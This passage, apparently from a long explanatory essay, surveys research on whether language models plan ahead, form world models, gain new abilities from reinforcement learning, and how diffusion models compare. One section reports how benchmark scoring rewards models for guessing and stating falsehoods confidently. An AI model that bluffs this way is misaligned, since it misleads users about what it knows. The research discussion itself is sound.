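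The difference may come partly from the tests. When Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme and then deleted the first line, the second line led the model to the new rhyme about as often as an unchanged line led it to its own rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while it filled in the last word. This may have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words. They also tested only Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the larger of these showed slightly more evidence of preparing for the rhyme.

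### Planning one word ahead

Planning over a single word is easier to find. In a comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher from the Claude study describes how the model answers "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To choose "An" instead of "A", the model has to work out the word that follows first. The loss rewards this directly, because the planned word determines the next token.

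Hanna and Ameisen tested the same ability in Qwen3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 4 and 8 billion models did better, and the 14 billion model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

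The models had features for "accountant" that were active before they wrote the article "a" or "an". Turning these features off made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller models had part of the mechanism but activated it too weakly. For "a", the changes had almost no effect, probably because the models produce "a" by default and need to plan only for "an".

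Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn, so a model learns simpler ways of lowering its loss first. They also found that the mechanism for "an" differs from the one for rhymes. If models learn planning one task at a time, finding it in one task doesn't show that the same model plans in another.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of planning and improvising within a single model. They gave the couplet about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its features for "habit" had any effect until the last word, so it improvised the rhyme. But it sometimes planned when writing code. In a program that sorts pairs by their second item, a feature for "1", the index of that item, was already active when the model wrote a comma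 several tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On similar problems, the model improvised.

All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Planning was more common in the larger ones, which suggests that it is more common still in current models, but nobody has published comparable tests on the leading models.

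### How far ahead written reasoning looks

A model that writes out its reasoning might already have the answer before it begins. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of two models working through problems from twelve datasets. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

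In one task, the model had to determine whether a given digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer at successive points in the smaller model's reasoning.

| Digits still to count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The probe did no better than chance until the model had written out the last step, even though the whole list was in the prompt. A model that could count the list in a single forward pass would have had the answer before writing any steps. This result fits the theory that a long calculation needs a chain of thought because one pass has too few layers.

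On questions of general knowledge, the probes could sometimes predict the answer early. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when made to reply without reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues describe them as a vague sense of the answer rather than a worked-out plan. They also tried to predict the coming tokens. In the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time only for the next two tokens, except in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

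This horizon is shorter than models can reach when trained specifically to look ahead on path-star graphs, and shorter than the rhyme plans, which cover about eight tokens. But a rhyme is a single constraint determined by the first line, while the wording of a chain of thought is partly random, so no probe could predict every token. The experiment also used only probes, which may miss information that the model represents in a form they can't read.

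### Board positions, street maps and orbits

Researchers have used the same two tests to look for world models, which are internal representations of how the things described in the data are arranged and how they change. Board games are a convenient first case because researchers know the correct position at every move.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which placing a disc can turn over several of the opponent's. The training data never showed the board, but probes could recover the contents of each square from the model's hidden states. The researchers then changed this internal board, for example by switching the colour of a disc. The model began to predict moves that would be legal in the altered position, which showed that its predictions depended on the internal board.

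Ma and Rui cite this result along with a follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who showed that the model represents the board in a simple linear form. Linear probes had done badly in the first study because researchers used them to look for black and white discs, while the model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A probe can therefore fail just because researchers looked for the wrong variable.

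Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a much less orderly world model in 2024. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models nearly always chose a legal turn, and a probe could usually recover the current location. But a model with a coherent map should also accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same corner, and these models often didn't. The map the researchers reconstructed from a model's directions included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets.

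The flaws had little effect on ordinary trips, but when the researchers forced the model to take a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the share of successful trips fell from nearly all to about two thirds. Models trained on random walks through the city had more coherent maps and handled detours much better. The random walks included many odd routes, so an error in the map would have raised the loss more often.

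A second study led by Vafa, in 2025, tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits learns the law behind them. Newton's law gives the force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ as

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then fine-tuned it to output the forces and looked for a formula that matched its answers. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

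This is a problem for arguments such as Yudkowsky's that better prediction requires a theory of the underlying causes. It doesn't refute them, because a network can predict an orbit from its shape alone. A planet that has traced part of an ellipse will trace the rest, and the force law adds little to that prediction. The law becomes useful in unfamiliar cases, such as when a third body passes close by, but learning it would barely improve predictions on a training set with few such cases. The test also measures what a model can easily transfer to a new task after brief fine-tuning, so a model might contain information about forces that the test doesn't reveal.

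Training favored an accurate internal board more strongly in the Othello model, because one wrong disc in it can change which moves seem legal and soon raise the loss. Even there, the 2025 study found that models tended to treat two positions with different discs as alike if they allowed the same next moves.

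## What changes when the objective changes and the output stays the same

Training put little pressure on the orbit model to learn Newton's law, because the law barely improved its predictions. Reinforcement learning keeps the output format and the generation loop the same, but scores what the finished text achieves. Researchers can use this change of objective to investigate what causes a weakness. The weakness should persist if the output format or the generation loop causes it, but might disappear if it comes from predicting existing text.

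The experiment is confounded because language models normally begin as predictors, and reinforcement learning often also teaches them to write longer chains of thought, which give them more computation. An improvement can come from the new objective, the extra computation, or both.

### From predicting to steering

A well-known puzzle shows how the two kinds of training differ. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Suppose that 60% of texts containing the puzzle continue with "10 cents", 30% with "5 cents" and 10% with something else, and that a model's predictions match these frequencies exactly. Treat each answer as a single token.

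Further training on the same texts changes nothing on average, because the model's probabilities already match the frequencies. Reinforcement learning instead tries to increase the average reward, $J=\sum_i p_i r_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $r_i$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. With the softmax formula, the effect of raising the score $u_i$ of an answer is

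$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_i}=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

Here $J$ is 0.30, so the updates push the scores as follows:

| Answer | Probability | Average push from prediction | Push from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.60 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 5 cents | 0.30 | 0 | +0.21 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0 | −0.03 |

If training continues until "5 cents" has a probability of 0.98 and the other two answers have 0.01 each, the model's average loss on the original texts rises from 0.90 to 3.23. The model is now much better at solving the puzzle, although it is much worse at predicting what people write about it. Its accuracy on the puzzle is no longer limited to that of a perfect predictor, which reproduces the common error.

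A model can't try every possible long answer, so the training program works from samples. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the resulting "advantage" of attempt $i$:

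$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

$\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes all the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

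If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to learning. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would have at least one success in only 0.8% of groups of eight. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and pretraining supplies one.

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes the change as a shift from predicting to steering. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but it often writes a different punchline because later training discouraged swearing. Unlike in pretraining, the model's own tokens determine what comes next, so training can favour an early token for what it makes possible later. A sentence that starts a check of the arithmetic gets no reward by itself, but it becomes more likely if answers that contain it are more often right.

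The supplement also argues that training for pure prediction would probably lead to some steering eventually, because a good predictor has to direct its attention to the relevant parts of a problem. This argument is more speculative, and a network could direct its own attention without choosing its words to bring about a result.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

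Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts.

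In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

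Lucky guesses can't easily explain this. A program has to pass a series of tests, which is nearly impossible by guessing. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of them, and for 24 it had written at least one valid chain of reasoning. The base model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, though this test used only two problems.

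They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions solved more problems than its base model, whether the models were given few attempts or many. Distillation uses ordinary next-token prediction, so in these tests prediction extended what a model could do, while reinforcement learning did not. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so some of what the smaller model learned by prediction probably came from DeepSeek-R1's trial and error.

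Whether an ability was "already there" in the base model is partly a matter of degree. A softmax gives every text some probability, so with enough attempts even a program that types random tokens would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. The distinction is less clear for longer problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. Each correct step is common, but the model completes the whole solution only about once in a million attempts, so testers would probably never see it succeed. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution in 36% of attempts.

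Newer experiments support the view that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most probable token, solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Most of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

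Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model had learned in advance. They invented an arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers in a random order. In some problems the model has to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and has to find the starting number. It can work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and each method suits one kind of problem. They first trained models on worked examples with two to five operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine.

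Models that had learned only the forward method levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had learned only the backward method at about 50%. A model that had learned both at first picked between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose above 95%. It also made fewer mistakes in applying each method. But no model developed a method that was missing from its examples.

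Cai and colleagues found that, in five model settings, ordinary reinforcement learning left the average pass@256 half a point below that of the base models. They then looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, and trained it to predict written solutions to about 20 of them. This gave further reinforcement learning some successes to work with. After three rounds of both kinds of training, the average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models.

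### New procedures from old parts

The opposing results come mostly from tasks that require a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might double its last letter, so applying them in that order turns "abc" into "cbaa". The models first learned the single functions by next-token training. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then taught them to handle new pairs and longer chains.

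The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't either, so the training problems have to require combining functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up at high pass@k only on tasks they already do fairly well, where reinforcement learning has little to add.

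*ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling, according to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). However, it is hard to know what a large model's pretraining text contained, so Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language in which they could check every step.

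The language has rules for replacing strings with single letters. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements. In the later task, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for reaching the right letter. On the harder problems, the ordinary sequence of single replacements was too long to fit in 256 tokens.

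The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to take valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". At first it only became better at single replacements. It used shortcuts more often later, and by the end of training it had already found most of them earlier.

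Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared two objectives, reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning. In rejection fine-tuning, the model makes attempts, the program throws away the failures, and the model trains by next-token prediction on its own successes. Both methods used the same prompts, output format and test of success. The model improved faster at first with rejection fine-tuning but then levelled off, while with reinforcement learning it kept improving.

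The explanation is that prediction copies everything in a successful attempt, including its mistakes. The GRPO formula implies that the push on some feature of the attempts, such as an invalid shortcut, is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where $n$ of the $G$ attempts succeed, and the feature appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and that an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The result is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning never uses the failures, so it trains the model to imitate a shortcut that appears in half its examples. In the experiment, it did produce many more invalid shortcuts.

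The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on problems about simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. The starting version rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one kind of shortcut correctly in seven of nine cases, although training had never required it.

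This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure instead of only selecting one. Still, the problems were hard because the ordinary solution was too long for the token limit. The experiment shows that a model can develop faster methods, but it does not show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with a higher limit. The shortcuts also appeared only if the pretraining text often showed several replacements in a row, and simply showing more replacements did not help.

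Other studies found the same conditions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills in models that already had the component skills. These models kept their lead over the starting model at high pass@k, while models without the component skills lost it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested models on tasks that mix insertions and deletions. Training on single operations helped little or not at all with the mixed tasks, while training on mixed tasks improved performance on them without much change on single operations. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new kind of strategy.

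The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Reinforcement learning can produce procedures that a base model practically never uses, if the model already has the component skills, the problems require combining them, and at least a few attempts succeed. The reinforcement learning objective does not itself limit a model to the level of human text. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself without any human games, became stronger than the best human players. But a game of Go always has a winner, even between two beginners, whereas all of a weak model's attempts at a hard proof may fail. The experiments above used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than large developers can run, so they are better evidence of how the process works than of how far it can go.

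### Embers of autoregression

A model first trained to predict text may keep tendencies from that training after reinforcement learning. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) proposed looking for a model's weaknesses by asking what problem it was trained to solve. By that reasoning, a next-word predictor should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where that probability is irrelevant.

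McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this on five models and eleven tasks in the journal version of their paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

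GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. It was much better at a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places than at one that shifts them by 12, and the 13-place cipher is more than 100 times as common on the internet. It correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare variant.

Bayes' rule shows how such errors can arise. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by three to one, but the wrong word is ten times as common in that kind of sentence. Combining the two gives odds of ten to three for the wrong word. If the decoding were certain, the frequency of the words would make no difference. The effect is strongest where a model is unsure, and it should shrink as the model gets better at the task. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models, not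 that models can't produce them. They mostly asked for answers without a chain of thought.

The same researchers then tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks. When it had to form acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, it got 99.9% right. But its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging on the cipher from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, and on some rare versions of tasks that it did as accurately as the common ones.

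In some tasks, the difference in performance between common and rare versions came back when the problems were harder. For example, when all the words began with the same letter, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. Reinforcement learning had evidently reduced the effect without removing it. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the remaining effect comes from pretraining, because OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training. People also read bad handwriting more easily when the sentence is a likely one, so a preference for probable text is not unique to systems trained to predict the next word.

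*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) tests newer models for a related weakness, using questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. People usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

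In another set, the models read a description that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and had to choose which one it described. They were wrong between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. They often chose wrongly even when they could state the relevant fact when asked about it separately, so missing knowledge doesn't explain all the errors.

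Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often things occur together in pretraining text. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes that the question leaves the relative strength of the two associations unchanged, which is close to assuming the failure. They built the everyday questions from a collection of word associations and designed them to elicit wrong answers, so the results show that strong associations can still override a stated condition, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The questions also don't repeat the cipher tests, so they can't show how much the original effect has shrunk since o1.

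### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Changing the objective removes a fault only if the new objective penalizes it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages of training encourage models to state falsehoods confidently.

A pretrained model will produce some false statements if nothing in its training text allows it to distinguish them from true ones of the same form. Suppose a prompt reads "Her birthday is" and the model has no information about that person's birthday. Texts that begin this way nearly always continue with a date, so a good predictor spreads its probability over the 365 dates. Sampling from it then produces a specific date that is almost certainly wrong. The sentence reads like a statement of fact even though the prediction is well calibrated.

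Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at the birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who adjust their models to score well on such tests reward guessing.

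A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and "I don't know" earns zero, guessing with a probability $p$ of being right pays only if

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring because they don't think more hallucination tests would be enough while the most influential tests still reward guessing.

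On this account, confident falsehoods come from the objectives, not the output format, which can express doubt as easily as certainty. Better scoring would reduce these falsehoods only to the extent that the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and it would not supply a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday.

### Goals and experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection to building intelligence on prediction in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an intelligent system needs a goal, and that predicting the next token does not count as one because it changes nothing in the world. A language model learns what people would say in a situation, whereas an animal learns throughout its life by acting and finding out what happens. Without a goal, Sutton argued, there is no right or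 wrong thing to do, so the system has no basis for correcting its behaviour.

One reply is that the models in use today have had both kinds of training. When a model writes a program and training rewards it because the program passes its tests, the model has acted and learned from the result. Sutton's objection then applies only to pretraining. Patel similarly suggested that imitation gives a model a starting point for learning from experience. The evidence from GRPO supports this, since a model whose attempts all fail learns nothing, and pretraining makes the first successes likely.

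Sutton did not accept that imitation provides a useful starting point, because he thinks knowledge has to be about what will happen, which experience can confirm or refute. Pretraining does have a standard of correctness, the true next token, which sometimes records the result of an experiment. Sutton's objection is stronger for questions whose answers nobody has written down.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and AlphaZero's lead researcher, David Silver, expect that agents will learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, because human data will run out as a source of new knowledge. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. AlphaProof fits both Sutton's argument and Patel's reply, since it used human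 proofs first and experience afterwards.

After a model is released, its parameters usually stay fixed while it works. An agent can still read an error message and change its approach, because the message becomes part of its input. But it loses what it has worked out once the text is no longer in its input, unless it has saved notes. Neither the output format nor the generation loop prevents a developer from updating the parameters as the agent works, but it is hard to do this without damaging what the model already knows.

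### What the systems can and cannot do in late 2026

Earlier models seemed to have a basic limit in planning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tests Google's Gemini 3 Pro on problems with towers of labelled blocks. The model receives a scrambled list of which block is on which, finds the blocks it needs, clears away those on top and builds a new tower. Finding the right tower is a version of the path-star task, with the table as the central node and each tower as a path.

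Gemini found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. Two conventional planning programs, each limited to 60 seconds, began to fail at about 25. When the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract graphs that didn't mention blocks, Gemini still found some shortest plans, though it began to fail at smaller sizes than before. It could write out its reasoning before answering, so it did not have to find the right path within a single forward pass.

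Its reliability was much less impressive. Across all sizes, about 58% of its plans worked, and it found a shortest plan for 21% of the problems. When each tower held two target blocks, so that clearing one could affect the other, about the same share of plans worked, but it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems. The working plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

AI systems have proved mathematical statements that no person had managed to prove. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns how close efficient algorithms can come to the best answer. For example, suppose we want to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known algorithm always achieves at least about 87.8%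 of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November 2026, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

Text written by people contained no proof of either statement, so copying known answers can't explain these proofs. But the proofs don't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and search each contributed. Anyone can check a proof without knowing how the system that found it works, and for the same reason the proof reveals little about the system. To measure each contribution, researchers would need to compare the same system with and without each of the three, but companies often keep the details of training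 private, as OpenAI did with o1.

The same generation of models falls short on far more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data center.

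In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A proof checker can reject millions of failed attempts with little compute, but no program can check whether a report includes the most important finding. A model that misjudges its own drafts can't do that checking either. The contrast is what we would expect if reinforcement learning works best where results are easy to check.

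## What changes when the output format changes

Reinforcement learning changes what training rewards but not the output format. Two other families of models do change the format. Diffusion language models still write tokens, but they fill in a text in any order instead of from left to right. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) does not output tokens at all. If writing tokens from left to right were the main limit on language models, these alternatives should manage tasks that ordinary models of similar size and training cannot. If they only did the same tasks faster or learned them from less data, that would suggest a limit on efficiency instead.

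### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

The most common kind of diffusion language model learns by filling in blanks. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, describe the procedure. For each training text, the program draws a masking rate $r$ at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a blank with probability $r$. The network reads the whole damaged text, including what comes after each blank, and gives a probability for every vocabulary item at every blank. The loss for that text is

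$$L=-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid \tilde x)$$

where $M$ is the set of blanks, $x_i$ is the true token at position $i$ and $\tilde x$ is the damaged text.

Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and the text becomes "The ▢ sat ▢ the ▢ and ▢". If the model gives probabilities of 0.20 to "cat", 0.80 to "on", 0.40 to "mat" and 0.10 to "purred", the four errors add up to 5.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives 10.1, or 1.26 for each of the eight tokens. The division compensates for texts with few blanks contributing few errors.

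The model writes by filling in blanks after the user's prompt. In each round it predicts every blank, and the program keeps only the predictions with the highest probabilities.

| Round | Text after the round |
|---|---|
| (start) | The cat ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 1 | The cat sat ▢ the ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 2 | The cat sat on the ▢ and ▢ |
| 3 | The cat sat on the mat and purred |

Six tokens took three forward passes instead of six, but the program chooses the tokens in each round separately, so they may not fit together. Suppose a model considers "she sells" and "they sell" equally likely. If it chooses both words in the same round, half the results will be "she sell" or "they sells". *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) attributes the errors plain masked diffusion makes when it fills many blanks at once to this kind of clash.

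Diffusion models cannot always revise their work. In plain masked diffusion, a filled blank stays filled, because training includes no wrong tokens for the model to replace. To allow revision, some developers let the program turn doubtful tokens back into blanks. Others train the model with random tokens in place of blanks, so that it learns to treat any token as possibly wrong. Most large diffusion models also write in blocks from left to right, filling the positions within each block in any order.

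### Any order adds little, and erasing adds more

*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that filling in the easiest parts of a text first, instead of writing from left to right, adds little computational power by itself. The paper compared a diffusion model that fills one blank per pass with a left-to-right model that has the same kind of network and a few extra layers. The left-to-right model can imitate the diffusion model by writing each token along with its position, such as "position 6, mat". Attention can look up tokens in any order, so later passes can read this list as if it were the half-filled text. The list is longer than the text by only a constant factor, and a simple program can put the tokens in their places at the end. Ordinary models use a similar method when they work out a solution in hidden reasoning before writing the text that depends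 on it.

The benefit of filling several blanks per pass is speed. To find out whether a chain of links connects two points in a network of $n$ points, a diffusion model needs a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$, whereas a model that writes one token at a time needs a number proportional to $n$. Using fewer rounds takes more space, because the text must have room for all the work done in parallel.

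Both kinds of model have limited memory, because every token they write stays in the text and a long search uses up the available space. Yang and colleagues proved that a diffusion model with room for $S$ tokens cannot solve problems that need many more than $S^3$ steps in sequence. They then proposed a model that can also turn tokens back into blanks, insert new blanks and delete old ones. Its text only has to be long enough to hold what the calculation must store at any one time.

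Suppose a model tests every assignment of true and false to the 20 variables of a formula. A model that cannot erase would write roughly 21 million tokens, 20 for each of about a million assignments, while one that can erase could reuse the same 20 positions. With text of polynomial length, a model that cannot erase can solve only problems in P, which are solvable in polynomial time. Being able to erase extends this to PSPACE, the problems solvable with polynomial memory however long they take. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P.

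This is a difference in capability if the length of the text is fixed. But erasing text saves space, not time, so neither model could try all of the about $10^{15}$ possible assignments for 50 variables. An ordinary model can also avoid the limit if other software replaces old text with a summary, or if the model runs a program that does the search. Yang and colleagues accept that summaries would work in principle but consider training on them contrived.

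Their experiments suggest that editing makes some procedures much easier to learn. In one task, the model had to make a series of edits to cut a small network in two by removing as few links as possible. The editing model stayed above 99.9% accuracy on networks of up to ten points. An ordinary model trained to write out the same edits as tokens fell from 90% at four points to 0.3% at six. A tiny editing model with about 200 parameters also learned from two-bit examples to find the parity of a string of any length. It looks at the first two bits, deletes zeros and pairs of ones, and repeats.

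### Sudoku and other puzzles

Sudoku is the best-known case in which diffusion models seem to have an ability that ordinary ones lack. The solver must fill a grid so that no row, column or box repeats a digit, and the top left cell may be the hardest to determine. Yang and colleagues collected earlier results and added their own:

| Model | Training puzzles | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, cells in a fixed order | 1.8 million | 9.7% |
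| Left to right, trained with a helpful order | 1.8 million | 87.2% |
| Diffusion, basic version | 1.8 million | 6.9% |
| Diffusion, choosing the clearest cell next | 1.8 million | 89.5% |
| Diffusion with erasing | 100 | 99.3% |

The first four rows show that order matters a great deal, but a left-to-right model can learn a good order too. When it did, it came within about two points of the best diffusion model that could not erase. A model that could erase did better still, though it was trained on far fewer puzzles. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra steps, since each step is easier to learn when the model can take more of them.

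*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that diffusion models had a similar advantage on a path-finding task like Bachmann and Nagarajan's. Small ordinary models did little better than guessing when they had to look ahead two or more steps, and enlarging them from 6 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not solve the problem. A diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved the task at every distance. On Countdown, diffusion scored 91.5% and the ordinary model 45.8%.

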